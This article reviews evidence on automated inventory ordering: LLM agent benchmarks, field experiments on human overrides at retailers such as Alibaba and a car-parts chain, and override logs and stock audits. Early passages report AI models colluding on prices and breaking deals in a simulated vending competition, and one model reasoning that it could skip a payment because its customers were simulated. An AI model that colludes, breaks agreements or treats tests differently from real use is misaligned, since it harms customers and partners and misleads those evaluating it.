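Researchers have tested more recent models on a longer task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this benchmark from the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, though this doesn't mean that anyone has done so. According to Epoch AI, even the best models reach only a small fraction of that amount.

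Steel.dev reports that in the original version of the benchmark, every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was, so more memory would not necessarily prevent them. A spending cap would not catch a forgotten order.

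An August 2026 result comes from a version of the test in which models compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the $63,000, but competition may have limited what any machine could earn.

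The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A cap on orders doesn't prevent such behavior, and a company that judged its agents by profit alone might reward it. The final balance depends on pricing and negotiation as well as ordering, so a higher balance doesn't necessarily mean better stock management.

Agents may behave differently when they recognise that they are in a simulation. Slides from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026) give an example in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better than its test results suggest, or it might mistake a real order for a test.

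In Long and colleagues' experiment, the agent didn't have to recognise the game, because the first sentence of its instructions says that it is playing the Beer Distribution Game. The game and its well-known jump in demand from four cases to eight are probably in language models' training data. The agents' high costs suggest that this didn't help them much, but it still makes the standard demand pattern a poor choice for a test. A company can avoid both problems by testing the agent on the company's own past sales, with exactly the instructions it will have in live use.

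## Experiments: who should have the last word on an order

None of the simulations let a real person overrule the software. To find out whether overrides help, a company has to let people overrule the software in some places, stop them in others, and compare the results.

### A car-parts retailer that blocked some overrides

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer with about 2,800 stores. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. Its merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule the software and keep a product in a store. For each product, the retailer picked about 15% of the stores at random and followed the software there, whatever the merchants wanted. In the other 85%, the merchants decided. The comparison covers about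 4,400 products and more than half a million product-store combinations.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants were deciding whether a store should keep stocking a product, which differs somewhat from deciding a nightly order. An override could only keep more stock in the store, so a merchant who likes full shelves would err in the same direction every time, like the buyer with the bonus in the delegation example.

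Overrides lowered profits for mature and declining products but raised them for products in their growth stage. In the study's regressions, blocking an override on a growth product reduced profit by roughly three times as much as blocking one on a mature or declining product increased it. Judging from the figures, growth products probably made up only about a tenth of the cases, so they barely affect the average.

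Suppose 10 of every 100 cases are growth products and the other 90 are mature or declining products. Blocking an override loses €3 in each of the 10 and gains €1 in each of the 90. Compared with allowing all overrides, blocking them all gains 90 − 30 = €60. Blocking them only for mature and declining products gains €90, so a company that blocks them all misses a third of the possible gain.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that the merchants knew something that wasn't in the sales record. A brake disc for a three-year-old car model sells slowly today but will sell faster as those cars age. Software that relies mainly on past sales would treat it as a poor seller.

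The 5.77% is the net result of good and bad overrides, so it can't be used as the rate of wrong overrides in the review calculation. It also depends on how good these merchants and this software were. The more general lesson is that a company can often tell in advance which products benefit from a person's judgement, and write that into its rules.

### Store managers who order early, late or too much

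In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment that Liang Xu presented, store managers postponed orders that the software recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and ordered more than it recommended when they followed its timing.

In the running example, where the store sells 20 units a day, postponing an order by a day cuts the chance of avoiding a stockout from 95% to about 50%, the same as pausing the software for a night. A manager who orders when the stock position is still 140 carries about 40 units more than planned, or two days' sales. Raising an order from 200 to 240 has a similar effect.

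The study also describes a "compliance trap", in which managers followed the software least when its recommendations were most precise and most when they were least precise. The suggested reason is that managers accept help when demand is unstable and hard to forecast, but trust themselves when the task looks easy. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is weak evidence of how much harm this habit does.

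If the pattern is common, managers with a general right to override will mostly change orders that were already good. A company could instead block changes to orders for steady sellers and ask managers about products that are hard to predict. This only helps if the managers know something useful about those products. A merchant may know why a new brake disc will sell, for example, but perhaps nobody knows why a novelty mug sold 40 units last Tuesday.

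### Alibaba's buyers against its algorithms

*AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, that made the algorithm's order final for some buyers. Alibaba's buyers had traditionally received recommendations from algorithms and could ignore them. Three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba.

According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the contest ran from August 2020 to November 2021 on Tmall Mart, one of Alibaba's online shops, after an earlier test at a supermarket in Shanghai. *AI vs. Human Buyers* reports that the algorithms reduced both stockouts and inventory.

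During the pandemic, products that people managed had larger orders but also sold out more often, although larger orders normally lead to fewer stockouts. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, attributes this to the suppliers' response. When every retailer orders more at once, a large order takes longer to arrive and the supplier may not fill all of it. In Xin's illustration, a store that doubles its order from 200 units to 400 waits 30% longer, 5.2 days instead of four, and the share delivered falls by 20%, so it gets about 320 units. The researchers' later algorithm included an estimate of this response.

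Part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation. Products in very high demand attract large orders and sell out often, whoever places the orders. To rule this out, a study would have to compare buyers and algorithms on similar products. Chicago Booth reports that the algorithms did best on slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes rather than toilet paper, and had taken over all of these by the end. Simply comparing the two groups' stockouts at that point would be unfair to the buyers.

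The researchers estimate that for goods selling $10 million a day, the first algorithm could add $19 million a year to profits and the later one $31 million, or roughly 0.5% and 0.8% of sales. The company still ended up dividing the last word between people and the algorithm by product. Each buyer managed 70% fewer products, which left time for bestsellers. People also remained necessary for products with frequent promotions and price changes, which require coordination with marketing, and for talking to suppliers, who may share information that no algorithm has.

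### Newer trials compare one algorithm with another

At large online retailers, the "existing system" in a trial may itself be an algorithm. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describes an ordering system that learns from replayed historical data. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports on that system's live trial and two randomised trials of a successor at "a large e-retailer". The trials lasted several months and covered thousands of products. Each compared the learned system with a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target level.

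In the first trial, inventory fell by 15.2% with no significant change in sales. The successor also accounted for suppliers who deliver only part of an order. In one trial, it held 11.1% more inventory than the rule and raised sales by 3.4%. In the other, it held 3.3% more inventory and raised sales by 1.8%. Random assignment makes these results fairly trustworthy, but they don't show whether buyers would have done better or worse.

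Two Chinese companies have published more recent trials. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now orders every product Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a new model on snack foods at JD.com. Both papers measure inventory by turnover time, roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse.

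| Trial | Products | Compared with | Turnover time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2024 | A selected 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | 9.5 days shorter | Stockout rate down 0.83% |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old algorithms | 1 day shorter (imported), 2 days (domestic) | No distinguishable change in stockouts |
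| JD.com, September 2025 | 331 products | Similar products under the old algorithm | 5.3 days shorter | In-stock rate up 2.29% |

The first row almost certainly overstates the benefit. Alibaba picked products with serious inventory problems, and such products tend to improve even if nobody does anything, because some of the problems are temporary. Comparing them with the other 90% doesn't remove this effect. When the company extended the system to all imported products, the gain was one day. That estimate is also imperfect because the old algorithms ran only in a simulation, although it used actual delivery times from April.

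Alibaba estimates that the April improvement reduced its inventory by 350 million yuan, assuming a total of 5 billion. This saves about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs.

JD.com's result is also smaller than it first appears. The two groups of products already differed in September 2024, before the new model existed. When the researchers adjusted for this, the gain in the in-stock rate fell from 2.29% to 0.47%, so about four-fifths of the original gain came from the earlier difference. The adjustment affected the improvement in turnover time less, leaving it at 4.1 days. Holding costs rose by 3.7% over the year, compared with 22% in the comparison group. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

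People could still intervene at JD.com, but rarely did. Managers chose products with high "automation rates", meaning that the company carried out most of the algorithm's orders unchanged. This makes the comparison between algorithms cleaner, but the result is less useful for products whose orders buyers often adjust. Xie and colleagues don't say whether Alibaba's buyers could change orders during their trials.

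JD.com's researchers also tried to use people's judgement without giving them the last word. Their model ordered too little before a big promotion, when the company wanted to stock up, so they trained it further on a small set of decisions by experts. In a replay of a past promotion, this brought total costs to 11.2% below those of the existing system, compared with 9.9% without the extra training. This method applies the experts' judgement, including any mistakes, to every product.

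Alibaba's system has ordering logic built in as well. A neural network learns a target level for each product, and the software orders the difference:

order = target − (stock on hand + goods on order), or zero if this is negative

A second rule scales orders to past and forecast demand. In an offline test on data from early 2025, using the same training method without either rule increased the share of days products were out of stock by 10 percentage points and the time stock was held by six days.

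This logic doesn't limit what the software may do without approval, although Columbia Business School describes it as guardrails. The network can learn a higher target and so order any quantity. Xie and colleagues note that their rules guide the training without restricting the policies the model can learn. A company that wants to stop an order for 2,000 units still needs a cap on order size.

### Three ways to share the decision with an LLM

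In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), Baek, Fu and colleagues ran a classroom experiment that varied who decided the order. Each of the 69 participants could play three games, each of which involved ordering one product over many periods. In one game, the player saw a formula's recommendation and chose the order. In another, the player saw an LLM's recommendation and reasoning and chose the order. In the third, the LLM placed the orders, and the player could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers randomly assigned these arrangements to games and registered their hypotheses in advance. They also ran the formula and the LLM without people.

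| Who decides | Mean score (normalised profit) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM alone, using the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person who sees the LLM's recommendation | 0.534 |
| LLM, with guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People with the final say scored higher than both the formula and the LLM, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. When people instead gave the LLM guidance every four periods, it scored slightly lower than the LLM alone, and clearly lower than people who made each decision themselves. This raises doubts about companies' plans to have managers set the direction while an agent does the ordering, although Baek and colleagues note that better models or more frequent guidance could change the result.

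Having a person approve each decision worked best, but the game understates the work and delay this involves, because each player handled only one product and orders weren't held up waiting for the player to read them. A chain that places 100,000 orders a night can't have a person approve each one. It would be more likely to use review by exception, which the experiment didn't include.

It does offer good clues about which orders to send to a person. Players tended to depart from the LLM's recommendation just after demand had jumped. For a blazer, they ordered less than the LLM recommended in summer and more towards autumn. In the third game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as goods on the way and so ordered too little. The LLM didn't always detect this. Players did better by writing off the missing goods and ordering more. A company can set up an alert, without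 an LLM, that sends every seriously overdue delivery to a buyer.

Baek and colleagues also asked whether individual players really gained. The average could rise even if weak players simply copied the LLM and strong players ignored it, in which case nobody would do better than both the LLM and their own unaided play. Each person played each game only once, so the researchers couldn't measure the gain directly. They derived a minimum instead. Let a be the better of two scores, the LLM's and the one the person would get without it, and let b be the person's score with its help. Then:

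share of people who gain ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of P(a ≤ t) − P(b ≤ t)

If 70% of people have an a of 0.5 or less, but only 30% have a b that low, at least 40% must have gained. In the three games, the estimated minimum share who gained was 60%, 30% and 36%. But with about 21 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 to 20 percentage points, so the true minimum may well be lower.

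The same paper compares an LLM with a fixed formula, which the Beer Game studies did not do. Across 1,320 simulated ordering problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on its own, the formula scored 0.445, and the LLM given the formula's recommendation scored 0.538. The formula weighted old and recent demand equally, so it was slow to respond to changes in demand. A formula that adapted faster would be a stronger baseline.

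### Small adjustments and private information

A company can let people make small changes to an order, rather than giving them full discretion or none. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast students' test scores for money and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Narrow limits on the adjustments worked about as well as wide ones, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't care much about the amount.

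Letting buyers adjust orders within a limit is a cheap remedy for a company whose buyers ignore the software. If they may change an order by up to 10%, an order for 200 units can become anything from 180 to 220, and a bad adjustment costs little. But the experiment tested whether people would use an algorithm, and results improved mainly because they used it more. It doesn't show that their adjustments were good. A narrow limit also blocks the rare large change that matters most. If roadworks will halve the store's sales, the right order may be 100 units, but the buyer can't go below 180. Larger changes should therefore go to a second person, with a reason, rather than be forbidden.

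Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong studied how well people use information that an algorithm lacks in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026). Participants predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had such information. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not their information was valuable.

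Suppose a buyer always orders the midpoint between the software's proposal and their own estimate. On an ordinary day, the software correctly proposes 200 units and the buyer estimates 240, so the buyer orders 220, which is 20 too many. On a day with roadworks, the software still proposes 200, but the buyer correctly estimates 120 and orders 160, which is 40 too many. The buyer should have relied more on the software on the first day and less on the second.

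It would be better to start from the software's figure of 200 and subtract 80 for the roadworks, and to leave the software's figure unchanged on ordinary days. In the experiments, telling people which information the algorithm used cut their errors by about a quarter, and training them to adjust only for information the algorithm didn't have cut errors by about a third. An ordering screen could do both by listing the software's inputs and displaying the question "What do you know that isn't on this list?" before a buyer can change an order. A buyer who has no answer probably shouldn't change it.

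### Failures too rare for a trial

Randomised experiments like these are the best available evidence on the average effect of discretion, but experiments of this kind measure rare disasters poorly. In the earlier example, a data error inflates the orders of all 500 stores on 1% of nights, at a cost of up to €2.5 million. A 30-day trial has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing this error. A company could then conclude that human review only adds cost, and remove the people who would have caught the inflated orders.

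Running the trial longer doesn't always help. If both groups of products use the same sales feed, a fault in the feed affects both, so the difference between them, which is all the experiment measures, may hardly change.

Xie and colleagues found that turnover was 20% lower in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. They chose these months because they are fairly calm, with no major promotions, which makes the two years easier to compare. But the result is weak evidence about November, when Chinese online shops hold their biggest sales. A short trial also ends before buyers lose the skills that Bainbridge described, so they may supervise better during the trial than they will after two years of watching.

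These experiments all concern stock, and a similar one for rerouting would be much harder to run. A company would have to assign each disruption at random to the software or to a planner. Suppose the cost of a disruption has a standard deviation as large as its mean, which is plausible when a few delays cost far more than the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average cost, the company would need about 1,570 disruptions in each group. At 40 disruptions a quarter, the experiment would take almost 20 years. Detecting a 30% difference would take a little over two years.

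The two groups would also interfere with each other. If the software books the last trucks within a minute of a landslide, the planners handling other disruptions that day will find none left, and their results will look worse than they would have without the software.

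## Company records: how people override automatic orders and routes

Many companies already have some evidence of whether their planners help, though few will run an experiment for years to find out. If ordering software stores both its proposal and the final order, every difference between the two is an override, and the company can use later sales and stock records to check how it turned out. These records cover thousands of ordinary decisions at little extra cost. Their weakness is that people chose which orders to change, so the changed orders may not be comparable with the rest.

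### Why overridden orders can look worse than they are

Suppose a store places 1,000 orders. The buyer leaves 900 ordinary ones unchanged, and 45 of those products (5%) run out. The buyer increases the other 100 because of a street festival that isn't in the software's data, and 20 of those products run out instead of the 30 that would have without the change. The overrides prevented 10 stockouts, but the log shows a stockout rate of 20% for overridden orders and 5% for untouched ones, which makes overriding seem to quadruple the risk.

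The same problem can make overrides look more effective than they are. Managers in the "compliance trap" mostly overrule the software on products with steady demand, which seldom run out whatever anyone does. In a raw comparison, the managers' overrides would appear to be the reason for the few shortages.

Comparing orders for the same product, store and weekday, with similar stock, helps, but it can't account for the festival that was the only reason for the override, because the festival isn't in the data. Blocking some overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did, solves this problem. Otherwise, researchers need statistical corrections, which rest on further assumptions.

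### Moving orders to quiet days

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examines 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets of one chain. It reports that store managers consistently moved orders the software had proposed for busy days to earlier, quiet days.

Suppose the software schedules 100 cases for Wednesday and 300 for Friday, and the staff can unpack 200 a day. If the manager moves 100 of Friday's cases to Wednesday, the staff can finish on both days, but those 100 cases sit in the store two days longer. Software that counts only the cost of holding stock would rate this change as a mistake.

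The researchers inferred the managers' reasons from the kinds of product they moved. Several product features predicted the moves, including case size relative to average sales, shelf space and uncertainty of demand, which suggests that the moves weren't random. According to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a later study by Özdemir and Tenhiälä, the managers preferred to receive larger items earlier, which makes sense because a delivery of kitchen roll takes up a lot of room on a busy day. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were allowing for the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the software ignored.

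Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a rule that adjusts each proposed order the way the managers typically would. The rule draws on management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers decide well on average but inconsistently. A formula fitted to their past decisions keeps their average behavior and removes the inconsistency. The researchers found that the rule spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar number of days of inventory.

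This is good evidence that the software left something out, but weaker evidence that the chain made more money. A manager who has to get Friday's delivery onto the shelves benefits from a quieter Friday even if the chain's wage bill stays the same. The chain would have to compare the total cost of overtime, stockouts and waste before and after the change to find out whether it benefits too.

The study also suggests that when managers make the same override every week, the chain should build the reason for it into the ordering formula. Once the formula accounts for handling work, managers no longer need to correct thousands of proposals by hand, and the remaining overrides are more likely to reflect new information.

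### Cutting an order after a stockout

Özdemir and Tenhiälä found that after a product has sold out, people become more likely to order less of it than the software proposes. They attribute this to censorship bias, the tendency to treat recorded sales as total demand even though sales records miss the demand that went unmet while the product was out of stock.

Suppose a store could sell 20 trays of lasagne a day and has 45 trays to last three days. It sells 20, then 20, then 5, and the shelf is empty for the rest of the third day. The software estimates the lost sales from the rate before the shelf emptied and, leaving safety stock aside, proposes 60 trays for the next three days. The person in charge sees that the store sold 45 and orders 45. The store loses 15 sales again, which costs €30 at a margin of €2 a tray. Recorded sales are again 45, which makes 45 look like the right order.

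All this assumes that the software corrects for lost sales. If it doesn't, it will propose 45 itself, and someone who remembers that the shelf was empty will need to correct the order.

The researchers analysed 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and ready-made meals in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. Staff cut the software's proposed orders in 20.7% of cases if the product had run out in the previous seven days, and in 14.6% otherwise. Across all decisions, including those where the software proposed nothing, the gap was about 3.4 points. Adjusting for the product, the store, the date and the size of the proposal reduced it to 1.9 points, so part of the gap has other causes. The remaining 1.9 points represent an increase of about a fifth relative to the 8.6% of all decisions in which staff cut orders.

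The effect could be tiny, since the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 3.7 points. Each store also assigns one person to each product group, so the data may describe the habits of only six people. Özdemir and Tenhiälä added two more stores in *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* and found a somewhat weaker link in the same direction.

They also tried other definitions of "recent". A stockout in the last one or two days had no significant effect on cuts, perhaps because people still remembered the empty shelf. If so, an on-screen note such as "sold out on Wednesday" might prevent some of the mistakes. The screen in these stores showed past sales but no such reminder.

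People also cut orders that were large by recent standards, which the researchers interpret as anchoring on past orders. A proposal twice the size of the recent average was roughly 3.5 percentage points more likely to be cut than one of average size. They call this the stronger bias, but the ranking depends on the order size used for comparison, since a proposal 50% above average would have about the same effect as a recent stockout.

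### Whether the cuts did harm

A product that has recently run out is more likely to run out again, even if staff don't change the automatic order. In one of Özdemir and Tenhiälä's models, a recent stockout raised the risk of another by 6.5 percentage points when staff accepted the system's proposed order and by 22.2 points when they reduced it.

Selling out of fresh food can be a good result, since a store that sells its last lasagne an hour before the next delivery has ordered almost perfectly. The researchers therefore separated stockouts on the last day before the next possible delivery from earlier ones. A recent stockout combined with a cut predicted only the earlier stockouts, which makes it more likely that the cuts did real harm.

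To deal with the selection problem, the main model estimates two equations together, one for whether a person cuts the order and one for whether the product runs out. The model allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated, and the estimated correlation is −0.18. So staff tended to cut orders for products that were less likely to run out than the data would predict, apparently because some of them had relevant information that the data didn't include.

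This correction works best with variables that change the chance of a cut but don't otherwise affect stockouts. The researchers' variables include package size, price and hot weather. Hot weather is a doubtful choice because it can easily change how many ready-made meals customers buy. Their main alternative models give similar results but rely on the same variables.

The researchers then asked what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts. They compared three rules using 842 cuts made a year later at two other stores. Of these cuts, 154 preceded a stockout. A cut counted as small if it was below the average of eight units and large if it was above.

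| Cuts blocked | Number | Share that preceded a stockout | Estimated benefit for each €1 of extra inventory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 20% | €0.61 |
| Large cuts | 293 | 15% | €1.55 |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 40% | €4.26 |

Blocking cuts after a recent stockout would have affected 15% of all cuts but a third of the cases that ended in a stockout. This rule was also by far the most profitable.

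The exercise replays old data, so it assumes that when the software blocks a person's cut to an order, that person changes nothing else. In practice, they might order less the next day to make up for it. The exercise also assumes that blocking cuts would have prevented every stockout that followed one, although it would only have delayed some. The benefit of blocking cuts is smaller if customers who can't find lasagne buy another ready meal, and larger if they move to another shop.

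In 77 of the 128 blocked cases, no stockout followed the cut. A chain that blocked them all would prevent some well-judged cuts of short-lived products. It could instead show the estimated lost sales and let the person make the cut after giving a reason. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest such a warning but didn't test it.

### Changing the forecast and changing the order

Many planners adjust the demand forecast instead of the order. According to Özdemir and Tenhiälä's summary of the research, small adjustments tend to make forecasts worse. They also cite Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), who found that downward adjustments tend to make forecasts more accurate. People are usually optimistic, so someone who lowers a forecast is more likely to have a good reason.

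Blocking small changes to orders and trusting cuts, two rules these findings might suggest, both work badly in the supermarket data. Blocking small cuts cost more than it saved, and cuts made soon after a stockout were often followed by another stockout.

One reason is that an order includes safety stock. In the running example, someone who lowers the reorder point from 100 to the expected sales of 80 removes all the safety stock and leaves the store with an even chance of running out. A company that judges its planners by forecast accuracy could therefore reward them for a change that causes shortages when applied to orders.

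The two kinds of change also appear differently in company records. If a planner lowers the forecast and the software then recalculates the order, a log of orders alone will show no override. The company also needs to store the original forecast, or it will attribute any mistake in the planner's change to the software.

### Store managers in Ontario

At the Liquor Control Board of Ontario, the province's government-owned alcohol retailer, store managers decide when to order and how much. Headquarters sends them suggested quantities based on the previous week's sales. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) uses 677 days of records from 634 stores to examine whether headquarters should take over ordering.

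The researchers had no list of correct orders for comparison, so they inferred costs from the managers' behaviour. Suppose two similar stores sell the same vodka at the same rate, but one manager orders 12 bottles every few days and the other orders 60 once a month. The second manager is behaving as if placing an order were expensive and storage cheap. For five popular products in each store, the researchers estimated four costs that would explain the orders: holding a bottle in stock, running out, placing an order whatever its size, and ordering each additional bottle.

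The estimates varied widely, and store characteristics such as size and location explained at most about half of the variation. Aguirregabiria and Guiton treat the rest as misjudgement by the managers. When they recalculated the orders without that misjudgement, average inventory fell from 26.8 days of sales to 22.1 and inventory costs fell by 12%, with almost no change in stockouts.

Ordering centrally from headquarters would avoid these differences between managers, but headquarters processes sales data a week late. In the researchers' simulation, central ordering still raises annual profit by 2%, or 34 million Canadian dollars.

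The 2% estimate is fragile. An earlier version of the paper (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2022) used records from the same stores and period but put the gain at only 0.4%, or 6.8 million dollars. The 2% is also an upper bound, because the model treats every unexplained difference as an error. If a manager orders small amounts because the stockroom is damp, and the data don't record the damp, the model counts a sensible decision as a bias.

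The model also underpredicts stockouts. It predicts them on about 0.03% of days for each product, but the recorded rate was 0.2% in stores near the better end of the range and 2.8% in stores near the worse end. The typical estimate of a stockout's cost was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore better evidence that some managers hold too much stock than that headquarters would keep the shelves full.

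In the simulation, the managers' "local knowledge" is only that they know last week's sales, while headquarters uses sales from the week before. Software that reads the tills every night would remove that advantage, which strengthens the case for automatic ordering. But the simulation can't measure how useful it is to know about roadworks or a festival.

The effect on profit also varied widely around the average. Leaving the decision to the manager lowered profit by at least 6.1% in the worst tenth of cases and raised it by at least 1.8% in the best tenth. Aguirregabiria and Guiton suggest letting skilled managers keep control and having headquarters place orders for the other stores.

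This is sensible if the company can tell who is skilled. The researchers found public career profiles for 143 managers, but education and experience mostly did not predict whether a manager's implied costs were too high or too low. There was some evidence that less skilled managers varied more. A company would do better to judge managers by the results of their overrides, but those results are hard to compare between stores, because a manager next to a stadium faces harder orders than one in a quiet suburb. If the company blocked a random tenth of overrides in each store, it could compare each manager with the software on that manager's own orders.

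### Packers, drivers and planners

People who carry out computed plans also depart from them. Özdemir and Tenhiälä borrow a distinction from research on warehouse packing by Sun and colleagues (2022). In an information deviation, the person has information that the algorithm lacks. In a complexity deviation, the person has trouble understanding the instruction and makes a simpler choice instead.

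A packer who uses a smaller box than the software prescribed has probably noticed that the goods fit, and Sun and colleagues count such changes as informed. A switch to a larger box is harder to interpret, because the software may have the wrong measurements for a product or the packer may not have found the arrangement that works.

Changes to a route are harder still to classify. If a driver reverses two stops, the vehicle's position data show the change but not the reason. The loading bay at the first stop may be closed until ten, or the driver may prefer to have lunch near the second. If five drivers make the same change at the same address, the opening hours in the system are probably wrong, and correcting them will improve later plans. If only one driver makes the change, a dispatcher should ask that driver for the reason.

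A record of reroutes contains the result of the route the company chose, but seldom that of the one it rejected. The landslide example is a partial exception. If the software books a truck, the company can still look up when the rail line reopened, and so test the decision without an experiment. Suppose it does this for 40 similar trucks and finds that the line reopened after one day in eight cases and after four days in the other 32. The eight trucks wasted €400 each and the others saved €1,100 each, so the bookings saved €32,000 overall.

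A company can't test a planner's refusals as easily. If the planner cancels a truck and waits for the train, the record shows when the train arrived, but not whether the truck would have arrived on time. A careful company would save the truck operator's quote and later check how other trucks fared on that road. Otherwise it may wrongly assume that every cancelled truck would have been on time, which makes the planner's decisions look worse than they were.

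Rerouting can also produce a version of censorship bias. A planner who stops using a carrier after one late delivery collects no more evidence about it, so the late delivery remains its most recent result. The same problem can occur when software ranks carriers by past punctuality. To collect new evidence, the company can occasionally give the carrier a shipment with a few days to spare, so that another delay would do little harm.

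### Choosing which orders a planner sees

A company can train a model on its log to choose which orders to send to a planner. The model should predict where a planner's change would improve the result, rather than which orders the planner will change. In the supermarkets, a model that predicted changes would have picked out products that had recently sold out, where people's changes were especially likely to end badly.

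Özdemir and Tenhiälä's main model scored 0.79 on data they had held back. If one order led to a stockout and another didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier 79% of the time. But the model's inputs included whether a person had cut the order. A company that wants to choose orders before anyone has adjusted them would have to leave that information out and would probably get a lower score.

High risk alone isn't enough reason to review an order either. If the supplier has no lasagne, the store will run out whether or not a planner looks at the order.

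A company can measure the benefit of planners' changes directly by blocking some of them at random. Suppose it finds that letting planners change orders for new products gains €12 per order on average, before the cost of their time. For steady sellers the gain is €0.50, but when a steady seller has just run out, the company loses €6. If a review costs €4, only the new products should go to a planner. These averages already include the errors planners catch and the good orders they spoil, so the company doesn't have to estimate the two separately.

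The company can start with large groups like these and split them as it collects more evidence. It needs about 340 blocked overrides and about 340 allowed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the stockout rate from 37% to 27%. A single store might take years to collect that many for one kind of product, so a chain should first pool data across its stores.

Some overrides, such as cuts to orders after a recent stockout, are worth having a colleague check even before such a test. The two stores in the blocking exercise made 128 of these cuts across 320 products in 12 weeks. That is about five checks per store each week, compared with 35 if a colleague had to check every cut. A store with 2,000 similar products would need about 33 a week, which is still manageable.

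In Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's (2023) study of markdowns at the fashion chain Zara, some managers departed from the recommended prices more often when they had more prices to check. A rise in overrides during a busy season may therefore reflect overload rather than something new the planners have learned.

In the three-store data, staff confirmed 79% of the software's proposals unchanged, but the log doesn't show how many of those they had checked. The sample also left out promotions and nearly all public holidays, when staff are most likely to know something that the software doesn't, so it may understate what people can contribute.

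A company can make its log more informative by recording whether the person opened the order and asking for a short reason for each change. It can then check how often each reason proved right. For example, if buyers cut 50 orders because of roadworks and sales fell in 40 of those cases, they were mostly right, and the software should prompt them for input whenever the council announces more roadworks. If they cut 300 orders because the quantity "looked too high" and 120 of those products ran out, the software should show them the estimated lost sales before accepting another such cut.

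## Stock audits: errors that order limits do not catch

Override records cover only orders that the software proposed or a person placed. They rarely show orders that nobody considered because the stock record was wrong. Someone has to count the stock on the shelf to find those cases.

### An empty shelf with 12 units on record

A store's record shows 12 bottles of a shampoo, but the shelf is empty because thieves took some bottles and others broke. The reorder point is 10. Nobody can buy the shampoo, so the record stays at 12 and the software never orders more. Order caps and alerts for unusual orders do not catch the error, because there is no order to check. The forecasting software may also treat the weeks without sales as low demand and lower the reorder point.

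Phantom inventory is stock that appears in the records but is not there. If the records show 12 units and the reorder point is 10, a reviewer who checks the software's decision to order nothing will find it correct. Even random checks of such decisions miss the error unless the reviewer looks at the shelf.

Phantom inventory delays orders, and enough of it stops them. In the running example, the reorder point is 100 units, and 20 missing units use up the safety stock and leave the store with about an even chance of running out. If more than 100 are missing, the shelf empties before the record reaches the reorder point, and the software stops ordering.

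### How small losses add up

Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, simulated a year of unrecorded stock losses at a store. Customers want about 10 units a day, deliveries take three days, and the software orders 50 units when the total on hand and on order falls to 41. Without losses, the store fails to meet 0.5% of demand. It fails to meet 17% if unrecorded losses equal 1% of demand, and more than half if they equal 2.4%.

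A rough calculation gives almost the same answer for the 2.4% case. About 0.24 units disappear on each day that the shelf has stock, so the missing units reach 41 after about 171 such days. The software then permanently stops ordering, which leaves 194 days without stock, or 53% of the year.

Fast deliveries made the problem worse. A store that receives goods immediately can set a low reorder point, so fewer units have to go missing before orders stop. With no lead time, a 1% loss left three-quarters of demand unmet. Extra safety stock helped, but to keep unmet demand at 0.5%, the store had to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 for losses of 1%, and to 145 for losses of 3%.

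The simulation assumes that nobody corrects the record all year, though in a real store somebody would probably notice the gap on the shelf. The loss rates are realistic. Kang and Gershwin cite a European industry survey that put retailers' unexplained losses at about 1% of sales.

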